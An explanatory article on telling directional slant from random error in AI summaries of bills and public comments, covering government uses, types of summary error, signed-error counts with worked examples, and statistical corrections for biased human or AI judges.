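# Telling directional slant from random error in AI summaries of bills and public comments

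## Errors and slant in AI summaries of bills and public comments

Government offices use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize bills, amendments and public comments that officials have too little time to read in full. The summaries contain errors, some of which favour one side of a policy dispute. A side is a position on the policy, such as support for or opposition to a proposed rule, and a dispute may have more than two. Over many documents, errors favouring different sides may roughly cancel out. If they do not, and neither chance nor the mix of documents explains the imbalance, the summaries have a directional slant. An official who relies on them then gets an impression of the dispute that favours one side, even if each summary looks acceptable by itself.

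### Who uses AI on bills and comments

The French finance ministry published an early and detailed account of such a system. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a model adapted from Meta's LLaMA to summarize amendments to bills. Ministers need a short factual summary of each amendment before a debate, and the first reading of the 2024 finance bill alone drew about 5,400 amendments. Ten experienced tax drafters rated summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written each summary. The model's summaries averaged 15.1 out of 20, and those by the drafters and their colleagues averaged 16.5, with scores varying widely in both groups.

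The French team also tested the model for political bias, but not in its summaries. They gave it the openings of English sentences about political ideologies, such as "The core principle of council communism", and measured how often it completed them with hurtful language. The rate was 0.59 per cent for right-wing prompts and 0.21 per cent for left-wing ones. They did not compare how often the model misreported amendments from different parties.

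In the United States, current uses mostly involve public comments, which citizens, companies and associations submit on proposed rules. Machines have sorted these comments for years. Before that, contractors photocopied the comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by category, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (July 2026). Newer tools also write summaries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters on a page last updated in October 2025 that it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate the arguments in them and summarize individual comments. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) linked the notice to the agency's plan to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, a proposal that drew thousands of comments.

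On the same page, EPA assures commenters that humans draft its responses. That assurance is only loosely consistent with the agency's 2025 inventory of AI uses. According to an April 2026 article in the National Law Review, the inventory lists a pilot in EPA's Region 8 office that uses generative AI to summarize comments and prepare draft responses. EPA does not class the pilot as high impact, reasoning that the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

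Some agencies use AI to classify commenters' positions. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. Many individual errors by such tools have a direction, since labeling an opponent as neutral, for example, lowers the count of opponents. The CDC began this work in July 2023, with comments on a change to its foreign quarantine rule. *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, the Department of Health and Human Services' inventory entry for the CDC tool, lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as "missing or not available".

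*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that U.S. agencies will keep using language models in rulemaking whichever administration is in office. The British government has built a tool, Consult, that groups consultation responses by theme.

### Why a lost argument matters in rulemaking

A US agency that wants to issue, change or repeal a rule must usually follow section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Aida's *Ticking the Boxes* describes the three steps. The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule. It then takes public comments, which go into the docket, the official file of the rulemaking. Finally, it publishes the final rule with its answers to all significant comments. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that could change the rule or undermine the reasons for it.

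Agencies have to answer comments because courts check how they reached their decisions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, an agency must weigh the relevant factors, explain its action and consider what commenters tell it, and it may not fully prejudge the outcome. If a serious objection goes unanswered, a judge cannot tell whether the agency weighed it and may send the rule back. Former federal officials told Lee that courts could overturn actions in which agencies had relied on AI.

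The content of a comment matters more than the side it takes. EPA tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often informs the agency more than a thousand form letters. A summarizer could therefore count supporters and opponents perfectly and still seriously harm one side by omitting the one argument the agency would have had to answer.

### Hallucination, omission and misquotation

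Take an invented rule that would make water utilities test for lead twice a year instead of once. The manager of a small utility sends in this comment, also invented:

> I support testing twice a year. Our last annual test missed a rise in lead that a resident found with her own kit. Utilities with fewer than 1,000 customers should get an extra year to comply, because the only certified laboratory in our county has a four-month backlog.

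One summary of a comment reads: "A utility manager supports testing twice a year, asks for an extra year for small utilities, and warns that water bills will rise." The comment doesn't mention water bills. The warning is a hallucination, which is a statement in a summary that the source does not support.

Another summary reads: "A utility manager asks for an extra year for small utilities because of a laboratory backlog." Every word is true, but the summary leaves out the manager's support for the rule and the missed rise in lead, which is the best evidence in the comment. Any summary leaves most things out, so whether this counts as an error depends on what the summary had to contain. An omission is a point that a stated rule for summaries requires but the summary lacks. If that rule requires the commenter's position and each reason for it, this summary has an omission.

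A third reads, "A utility manager supports testing twice a year but calls the timetable 'impossible for small towns'." The manager did not write the quoted words. This is a misquotation, an error in which the summary either quotes words that are not in the source or credits real words to the wrong person.

Hallucination and omission don't always occur together, which is one reason to record them separately. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a study of automatic summarization, includes ratings of 180 patent summaries. Some scored high on accuracy, with no fabricated information, but low on coverage because they lacked essential content. Anyone who checks only for false statements would pass these summaries, as well as the one about the laboratory backlog.

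All three faulty summaries of the manager's comment help the rule's opponents by weakening the case for it. But the type of error does not determine which side it helps. A hallucination that turned the missed rise in lead into "several" missed rises would help supporters, while one that placed the utility in Ohio would help neither side. A signed error is an error labeled with the side it helps, or labeled as helping neither.

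### Random error, undirected systematic error and slant

Random error varies in direction by chance, so it favours no side on average. It still does harm, because a manager whose evidence the summary omits is not helped when it also omits an opponent's evidence from elsewhere in the docket.

Undirected systematic error depends on a feature of the document, such as its length or where a point appears in the text. Suppose a model tends to omit points near the end of long comments. If both sides write comments of similar length and structure, it omits about as much from each. If the opponents are trade associations that file forty pages each and the supporters are residents who write a paragraph, it omits far more from the opponents. The error is still undirected, because the model would omit just as much from a forty-page comment in favour of the rule.

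Directional slant is a consistent tendency of summaries to favour one side, beyond what chance and the make-up of the source documents explain. The make-up of the documents is usually harder to rule out than chance, because opposing sides in real dockets rarely write alike.

None of these definitions refers to intent. Slant is a pattern in the output, and it can be deliberate or arise unintentionally, for instance from the model's training text. Aida imagines an agency that instructs a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments" instead of neutrally asking it to respond to each comment. She adds that even neutral, well-meant prompts could yield more closed-minded drafts than human writers would produce. The output of the two prompts might look much the same, so evidence about intent has to come from the prompts themselves, the instructions to staff or the correspondence. Government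 Executive describes one such case, in which staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had ChatGPT judge whether humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. The prompts came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an agency tries two summarizers on the same 100 comments, of which 50 support a rule and 50 oppose it. The two sides' comments are alike in length and style. For each system, a checker finds 20 summaries with one error each, and every error helps one side or the other.

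| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Summaries without an error | 80% | 80% |
| Errors that help supporters | 10 | 2 |
| Errors that help opponents | 10 | 18 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven, if each side is equally likely | 1 | 0.0004 |

They are equally accurate. The last row treats each error as a fair coin toss. Twenty tosses have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences. Of these, 190 have exactly 18 heads, 20 have 19 and one has 20, so 211 have at least 18 heads. Another 211 have at least 18 tails, which also count because a lean towards supporters would have been just as notable. The probability is 422 divided by 1,048,576, about 0.0004, or roughly one in 2,500.

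Less uneven splits are much more likely to occur by chance. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce a split of 14 to 6 or worse about 12 per cent of the time, and 15 to 5 or worse about 4 per cent of the time.

The probability of such a split is 0.0004 if the errors have no lean. The probability that system B has no lean is a different number, which also depends on how common slanted systems are. The calculation also assumes that the 20 errors are independent, which may not be true in a real docket. Organized campaigns send thousands of near-identical letters (EPA posts one sample of an electronic campaign, with a count). If a system misreads one such letter and its 17 copies in the same way, the 18 errors are closer to one coin toss than to 18.

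The even split also does not show that system A has no lean. A system whose errors help opponents 60 per cent of the time would still produce exactly 10 errors in each direction in about 12 per cent of such trials, compared with 18 per cent for a system with no lean. Twenty errors are enough to reveal a lean as strong as system B's but far too few to rule out a moderate one, so testing for a moderate lean requires more documents.

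### What an ordinary quality score records

Researchers usually compare summarizers by scoring their output on a few qualities. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thomson*, the technical report on a family of Thomson Reuters models, using BillSum, a public collection of US bills. They had models summarize 3,269 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each summary with a reference and scored it on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination.

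If systems A and B are scored this way, and each system's 20 errors are equally serious omissions of one required reason, completeness drops by the same amount for both and the other four scores do not change. All five scores would also stay the same if every error in system B were reversed, so that 18 helped supporters and 2 helped opponents. Because the scores do not record which side an error helps, they cannot reflect a change of side, however careful the judge is and however many bills the test includes.

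More detailed scoring of this kind still doesn't show which side a summary favours. Chen and colleagues object that a single overall score "collapses several distinct failure modes into a single number". For legal question answering, they prefer to score precision, the share of claims in an answer that the reference answer supports, separately from recall, the share of required points that the answer covers. These roughly measure freedom from hallucination and freedom from omission, respectively. On a set of legal questions, this method had a correlation of 0.78 with the judgements of four legal experts, against 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall rating. It is better at identifying what kind of mistake a model makes, but Systems A and B could still tie on both measures. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a judge that scores four dimensions, including informativeness, faithfulness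 and conciseness, and none of those three measures which side a summary favours either.

The Thomson report also contains a benchmark for political neutrality, which Chen and colleagues list under safety and values, apart from the summarization tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 89.1 per cent on legal summarization, the group of four tasks that includes both sets of bills, but 31.3 per cent on political neutrality. The neutrality score is not a count of errors in the bill summaries, so it does not establish that they are slanted, but it does make a high summarization score a poor reason to assume that they are even-handed. Thomson-1.0-Large and GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, both scored 90.0 per cent on legal summarization, and a legislature choosing between them could not tell from that figure whether either model's errors split 10 to 10 or 18 to 2 between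 the two sides.

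## Finding errors and recording which side each one helps

Counting errors by side, as in the example of systems A and B, requires a judge, the person or AI model that decides whether a summary contains an error and which side the error helps. The judge needs a fixed procedure, such as a list of error types to check, rather than just an instruction to look for mistakes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to questions about research, and only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of hallucination without prompting. In a second round, using a list of error types, five found invented citation details. Some of the gain may come from a second look, but a fixed procedure takes little effort and leaves a record that others can check.

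### Matching claims in both directions

The judge splits the source into single claims, each small enough to be wholly right or wholly wrong. The utility manager's comment on lead testing contains five:

1. The manager supports testing twice a year.
2. The last annual test missed a rise in lead.
3. A resident found the rise with her own kit.
4. Utilities with fewer than 1,000 customers should get an extra year to comply.
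5. The only certified laboratory in the county has a four-month backlog.

The judge splits the summary into claims in the same way and matches the two lists by meaning, so a fair paraphrase counts as a match. To find hallucinations, the judge checks whether the source supports each claim in the summary. It then looks for each required source claim in the summary to find omissions.

*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) expresses the same idea as two subtractions. Software extracts factual items, such as numbers and dates, from the source, from the AI summary and from a reference summary that serves as the standard:

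- hallucinated items = items in the AI summary, minus those in the source or the reference
- omitted items = items in the reference, minus those in the AI summary

The first line compares the summary with everything in the source, while the second depends on what someone chose to include in the reference. Software can reliably subtract numbers and dates, but it would miss a summary that changed the manager's "support" to "oppose", so the judge has to compare whole claims.

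In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of news, government reports, meetings and other texts. Three annotators checked each summary sentence against the source and looked for each listed key fact in the summary. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.58 on the first task and 0.79 on the second. Apparently, people agree more easily on whether a short summary contains a given fact than on whether a long source supports a sentence.

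Judges sometimes disagree about whether a summary is faithful because its wording is ambiguous, and then neither answer is wrong. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, discuss a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The sentence fits the source if Brexit is a separate event, but not if it is something Trump commented on. They recommend identifying such summaries first and judging only the rest. In a study of slant, the judge should keep the ambiguous ones on a separate list, because a system could produce ambiguous sentences whose unfaithful reading usually hurts the same side.

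### Hallucinations and near misses

Subtle distortions of a source are harder to classify than invented facts, and they may be more common in policy work. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents on TikTok policy and litigation in the United States. Of 40 responses, 12 (30 per cent) contained at least one hallucination. Few of these were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without any basis in the text, or presented an attributed opinion as fact. In one case, a tool turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Errors of this kind usually favour one side, because the opinion belongs to someone in the dispute. The 30 per cent figure is rough, because the sample was small and one author did all the annotation.

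Judges need rules for such cases before they start. These would work for the manager's comment:

| Change | What the judge records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The summary drops a qualification | A hallucination, if the statement becomes broader or more certain | "The manager wants an extra year for utilities" (the comment asks for it only for small ones) |
| The summary softens or strengthens a verb | A hallucination, if the verb changes a duty, a degree of certainty or a speaker's credibility | "A resident claims to have found a rise in lead" (the comment reads "found") |
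| The summary states an opinion as fact | A hallucination | "Small utilities need an extra year" |
| The summary adds a true statement from elsewhere | A hallucination, because the source does not support it | "Lead is harmful to children" |
| The summary accurately reports a false statement | No error | The backlog is really two months, but the comment puts it at four |
| One claim has two faults | One error, rated by the worse fault | "All utilities need two extra years" |

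A summary that drops a qualification makes a claim that the source does not make, even though the error looks like an omission. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists dropped hedging as one of ten kinds of hallucination in its instructions to an AI judge of financial summaries, along with errors such as over-generalization, flipped negation and invented causes. If the dropped words form a separate claim and the rest of the summary is still true, the judge treats the gap as a possible omission instead.

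Verbs need particular care in bills. "Must" creates a duty and "may" usually gives a choice, so swapping them is always an error. In comments, "said" and "stated" are interchangeable, whereas "admitted" implies that the speaker had something to hide.

The judge also rates how serious each error is. In *Place Matters* (2025), a study of AI answers about local law, two lawyers called a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most, and a major hallucination otherwise. "Essential" needs a definition for each task. For a comment, it could cover the commenter's position and any argument the agency would have to answer. Hagar and colleagues sorted hallucinations into three grades and put half of them in the middle one, for false but plausible statements.

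Min and colleagues provide the best recent figures for a larger set of summaries. In English, six language models from 2024 averaged between 83.5 and 89.4 per cent on faithfulness, the share of sentences without a factual error. Newer models may do better.

### Misquotations

The first step in checking quotations is a text search, in which software looks for the quoted words in the source and flags any quotation it can't find. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of match: identical characters, text that differs only in capitals, symbols or formatting, and text with an ellipsis in the middle. Ellipses in policy documents deserve a closer check, since "we support the rule … if small utilities are exempt" and "we support the rule" can both pass a search, even though the second omits the condition.

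A quotation that can't be found word for word in the source may still keep the source's meaning. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 93 per cent of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42 per cent for Mistral Small 4. Most of the unmatched excerpts differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. A paraphrase in quotation marks is still a misquotation, but it often helps neither side.

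The judge therefore compares the quoted words with the closest passage in the source and decides whether the meaning has changed. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC found many altered quotations when they tested the free versions of four AI assistants in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which keeps the point but softens the tone. It also misquoted a statement on Turkey as saying that EU membership criteria "remain unmet", when the original said that they "are not up for negotiation", so a refusal to negotiate became a claim that Turkey had not met the criteria.

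A search also can't detect when a quotation is credited to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair," when a Ukrainian minister had said it. The judge has to check the name attached to each quotation, especially in summaries that combine several comments.

Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated AI assistants' answers to news questions. Of the 1,053 responses with direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Copilot. The assistants had to find their own sources, so the rate could be quite different for summaries of a supplied document.

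A quotation can also be accurate without fully supporting the claim it is attached to. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and support every claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. Most of the others had partial support. So after confirming that a quotation is genuine, the judge still has to check the sentence around it as an ordinary claim.

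### Omissions

To find omissions, the judge needs a list of the points the summary must contain, written before anyone reads the summary. A judge who has already read it may add a point because its absence is striking, or leave one off because the summary seemed complete without it, and either could favour one side.

Min and colleagues built their lists of key facts from categories. The categories for government reports included evaluations, recommendations, regulation and financial information, and those for interviews included main arguments, supporting examples and counter-arguments. GPT-4o proposed key facts from each source, and three models voted on whether to keep each one. An agency could use similar categories for comments, but which omissions count against neutrality depends on the baseline, discussed later.

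Measured this way, omission is far more common than hallucination. The same six models covered only 37 to 55 per cent of the key facts in English. An agency with a shorter list of key facts would find fewer omissions, so these figures don't mean that the models made errors in half of their work. But a summarizer has a lot of choice about what to include, and a system could favour one side through that choice without writing a false sentence.

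The EBU and BBC test used a stricter standard, counting a gap as significant only if it could mislead a reader. By that standard, 14 per cent of 2,709 responses had significant problems with context, a category that covers both missing facts and missing viewpoints. The accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives an example that obviously favours one side. Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

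### Detecting an omission by changing the source

Checking lists by hand takes a long time, and an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) therefore tests the summary indirectly, by changing the source. Changing a fact should make the text less likely as a summary of the changed source if it reports that fact, and should have little effect if it omits it.

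The method relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each next token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. The scoring model reads the source and then the finished summary, without writing anything itself. The average logarithm of the probabilities of the summary's tokens is the summary's log-likelihood, *L*. The researchers replace one fact in the source, leave the summary unchanged and calculate *L* again:

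drop = *L*(summary, given the original source) − *L*(summary, given the altered source)

One of the researchers' sources reported that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. One summary repeated the figure, and another said "a large share". The researchers changed "three quarters" in the source to "two thirds", "one half" and "one third" in turn and averaged the three drops. The average drop was 0.081 larger for the summary that repeated the figure, as it should be. A small drop suggests that the summary left out the detail that was changed.

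They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other was an edited version that left it out. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With up to three replacements per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four open-weight models, while the best rival method, which reads only the text, scored 0.640. When the researchers assigned the replacements to the wrong facts, using one replacement per fact, the result fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the specific fact being tested.

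However, it also responds to wording, since replacing a phrase with a synonym changes the likelihood. Once the researchers subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction faults, but excluding them made little difference. The test also used edited omissions and passages of at most 3,500 characters, conditions very different from a summarizer choosing what to omit from a forty-page comment.

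The scoring model does not have to be the one that wrote the summary, so an agency could check a closed commercial system with an open model. The agency would still have to choose the facts and decide which side each omission helps. Accuracy varied by type of fact. With a single replacement, the scores were 0.888 for quantities, 0.766 for qualifications and 0.719 for reasons behind decisions, but each group had only 20 to 24 pairs. If the differences are real, they could distort a study of slant. If one side argued mainly with figures and the other mainly with reasons, the method would detect more of the first side's omissions, and an even-handed summarizer would appear slanted against that side.

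### From single errors to a measure of lean

Before reading any summary, the judge writes down each side's position and main arguments. After classifying an error and rating its seriousness, the judge imagines the summary with the error corrected and records which side the error helps. If the correction would weaken one side's case or strengthen its opponents' case, the error helps that side. If the judge can't name an argument that the error affects, the judge records "neither". The commenter's position isn't enough to determine which side an error helps, since an error in summarizing a supporter's comment can make the supporter sound more persuasive.

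Recording each error's type and the side it helps allows separate measures for each type. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, developed two measures for gender and race that carry over to policy positions. A summarizer has inclusion bias if it is more likely to mention people from the source who belong to one group than those who belong to another. It has hallucination bias if the people it wrongly adds come more often from one group.

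Their measure of inclusion bias compares the odds that each side's points are included. Suppose a summarizer includes 60 per cent of the required points that favour a rule and 50 per cent of those against it. The odds of inclusion are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for points in favour and 0.5/0.5, or 1, for points against. The score is the larger odds divided by the smaller, minus 1, so it is 0.5 here and would be 0 if the odds were equal.

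The hallucination score measures how far the split between groups is from even. With two groups, it is the larger group's share minus one half. If 18 of 20 hallucinations help opponents, the score is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Neither score can be negative, so neither shows which side benefits, and chance alone usually pushes both above zero. A study of slant should also report each side's share.

Steen and Markert also found that ordinary documents can make such measures misleading. In two collections of news articles, 62 and 74 per cent of the gendered words were male, and articles that mentioned more men were more often about sport. They built crude summarizers whose behaviour they knew. One picked three sentences at random, and another deliberately picked sentences about men from sports articles and about women from family articles. Measured against an even split on the first collection, the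 random summarizer scored 0.15 and the deliberately sexist one only 0.02. Measuring against the balance in the articles correctly ranked the sexist one as more biased, with 0.10 against 0.02. But a third summarizer, which ignored gender but took more sentences from sports articles, scored 0.14 on that measure, worse than the sexist one. Correcting for how often each group appears is therefore not enough when the groups also appear in different kinds of text.

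The researchers therefore ran their main tests on news articles in which they had controlled the gender of the names. They tested BART, Pegasus and Llama-2, which are now of historical interest. Inclusion scores, which measured gender bias in which people from the articles the summaries mentioned, were between 0.00 and 0.04. Hallucination scores, which measured gender bias in the people the models added, ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. One version of BART added 267 people whose gender the researchers could classify, and 238 of them were men. That version often added CNN contributors, as if they had written the articles, whereas Llama-2 mostly added prominent figures from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. The inclusion measure could probably detect bias, because Llama-2's score rose from 0.04 to 0.71 when it was instructed to focus on women. Pooling the two types of error could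 have hidden the bias in the added people, because the models showed so little bias in selecting people from the articles.

### Eight signed errors from one bill

An invented bill puts the steps together:

> 1. A landlord must not take a deposit of more than one month's rent.
> 2. Section 1 does not apply to a landlord who lets fewer than four homes.
> 3. A landlord must return the deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends.
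> 4. The landlord may deduct the cost of repairing damage.
> 5. A court may order a landlord who breaks section 3 to pay the tenant up to twice the deposit.
> 6. The housing department must report on the effect on rents within two years.
> 7. This Act takes effect on 1 January 2028.
>
> *Explanatory note:* The limit will save the average new tenant $900 up front. Landlords' groups say that some owners may raise rents to cover the risk of damage.

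The judge's list of required points consists of the limit, the exemption, the landlord's duties and rights, the penalty, the start date and both statements in the note, but not the report on rents. The main objection to the bill is the burden on landlords, so the judge decides in advance that overstating the burden helps opponents and understating it helps supporters. An error is major if it changes whom the bill binds, what they must or may do, what they risk, or the substance of a main argument.

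Only then does the judge read the summary, which is also invented and worse than most:

> The bill limits deposits to one month's rent for all landlords, as several cities already do. Landlords should return deposits within 30 days. If they do not, a court will make them pay the tenant twice the deposit. According to the explanatory note, the limit "will save every new tenant $900". Owners will raise rents to cover the risk of damage.

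| | Summary | Source | Type | Seriousness | Side helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "for all landlords" | Exempts those who let fewer than four homes | Hallucination | Major | Opponents |
| 2 | "as several cities already do" | Nothing about cities | Hallucination | Minor | Supporters |
| 3 | "should return" | "must return" | Hallucination | Major | Supporters |
| 4 | "will make them pay … twice" | "may order … up to twice" | Hallucination | Major | Opponents |
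| 5 | "will save every new tenant $900" | "will save the average new tenant $900" | Misquotation | Minor | Supporters |
| 6 | "Owners will raise rents" | Landlords' groups say that some may | Hallucination | Major | Opponents |
| 7 | Nothing | Landlords may deduct the cost of repairs | Omission | Major | Opponents |
| 8 | Nothing | Takes effect on 1 January 2028 | Omission | Minor | Neither |

The missing report on rents isn't in the table, because the list did not require it. Row 4 has two errors, "will" for "may" and "twice" for "up to twice", but they count as one because they concern the same claim.

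Four errors help opponents and three help supporters. Of the five major errors, four help opponents and one helps supporters. Five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 37.5 per cent of the time, so this summary alone is no evidence of slant.

A second judge might argue that the error in row 3 helps opponents, because "should" makes the bill look weak and gives legislators less reason to vote for it. Recording it that way would make the split 5 to 2 overall and 5 to 0 among the major errors.

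## Whether the human or AI judges are themselves slanted

The dispute over "should" in the deposit bill concerns one label, and a few disputed labels should have little effect on the result of a large study. A judge who makes the same kind of mistake throughout is a bigger problem, because the final split then reflects the judge's errors as well as the summarizer's.

### How a judge's mistakes change the count

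Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 60 help a rule's opponents and 40 help its supporters. The judge identifies the helped side correctly 80 per cent of the time for both sides. It therefore labels 48 of the 60 errors that help opponents correctly, and mislabels 8 of the 40 that help supporters as helping opponents. That makes 48 + 8 = 56 errors recorded as helping opponents, so a true split of 60 to 40 appears as 56 to 44. Judging mistakes that are equally likely for both sides make a real slant look smaller, but on average they don't create one.

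A judge's mistakes can make an even-handed system look slanted if they are lopsided. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 50 that help opponents of a rule and 50 that help supporters, and the judge mislabels 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. The judge then credits opponents with 45 errors correctly and 15 wrongly, so the system appears to favour them by 60 to 40. A judge who likes the rule could easily do this in good faith, if unclear errors tend to look like attacks on it.

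Both results come from one equation. Let *t* be the true share of errors that help opponents and *p* the share that the judge records. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy on errors that help opponents, and *b* the accuracy on errors that help supporters. Then:

*p* = *at* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this simplifies to *p* − 0.5 = (2*a* − 1)(*t* − 0.5). At 80 per cent accuracy the multiplier is 0.6, so a lean of 10 points shrinks to 6.

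| True share helping opponents | Recorded, if the judge is 80% accurate for both sides | Recorded, if the judge is 90% accurate for opponents and 70% for supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 56% | 66% |
| 75% | 65% | 75% |

With the lopsided judge, a system whose errors help supporters two times out of three looks perfectly even.

Judges also overlook errors, and they may overlook more in one direction than the other. Suppose the summaries contain 50 errors that help opponents and 50 that help supporters. A judge who notices 90 per cent of the first kind but only 60 per cent of the second will find 45 and 30, which is again a 60 to 40 split. Rechecking the labels on those 75 errors would not reveal the problem, so someone also has to reread a sample of the summaries that the judge passed as clean.

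### Correcting the count with a hand-checked sample

Solving the equation for *t* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

*t* = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

For the judge who is 80 per cent accurate on both sides, the recorded 56 per cent becomes (0.56 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.6. For the lopsided judge, the recorded 60 per cent becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5. The values of *a* and *b* come from a validation sample, a set of errors that people label carefully by hand. The researcher counts separately for each side how often the judge gave the same label.

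Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges and work out how uncertain the result is. If the judge labels *n* errors, and the validation sample contains *m*<sub>O</sub> errors that help opponents and *m*<sub>S</sub> that help supporters, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*<sub>O</sub> + (1 − *t*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*<sub>S</sub>] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

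If the lopsided judge labels 500 errors and people check 100 for each side, the uncorrected share is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 64. The corrected share is 50 per cent, with an interval of roughly 38 to 61. The uncorrected interval is much narrower, but it misses the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these accuracies 10,000 times at each of 21 true values. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value except at a few points, while the corrected one did about 95 per cent of the time.

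The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak, because *a* + *b* − 1 is then close to zero and the standard error grows in inverse proportion to it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points this out for a judge with a value of about 0.44, which more than doubles any uncertainty. Having too few hand labels also makes the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, the validation sample for films had only three items of one type, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

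The judge also has to be as accurate on the full set as on the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption for 65,704 pairs of reviewers' points on scientific papers. GPT-5.4 decided whether the two points in each pair were similar. In a validation sample of 164 pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Because pairs from one paper are related, the researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. An agency could resample whole comments in the same way. But a judge may be less accurate on forty-page comments than on short ones. If mostly one side writes the long ones, the agency needs separate accuracy figures for long and short comments.

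A simpler correction subtracts the judge's average mistake. If the judge credits opponents with 60 per cent of the errors in a random sample and people credit them with 50 per cent, the researcher subtracts 10 points from the judge's figure for the whole docket. This works only if the sample has the same true split as the docket. The lopsided judge, for example, overstates the opponents' share by 10 points when the true share is 50 per cent but by nothing when it is 75. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not require the splits to match, so an agency could reuse a validation sample from an earlier docket if the judge is equally accurate on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets the same condition for reusing a sample for a different model. Using the judge's own labels to choose which errors to check would distort *a* and *b* unless the agency adjusts for it.

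### Why economists insist on validation samples

Economists who label texts with AI have the same problem. A researcher might have a model sort bills in Congress by topic and then ask how topics relate to the sponsor's party. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, advise researchers to first define the label they would give each text if they had unlimited time to read it, then label a small sample that way and use it to correct the AI labels.

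A model's scores on standard tests are a weak guide to how well it will judge slant, because performance on one task poorly predicts performance on a similar one. For example, one model could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32 but not (7/5)*x* + 31. In applications to finance and political economy, the choice of model or the wording of the prompt could change the size, statistical significance and even the sign of an estimate. In a study of slant, a change of sign would reverse which side the summaries appear to favour.

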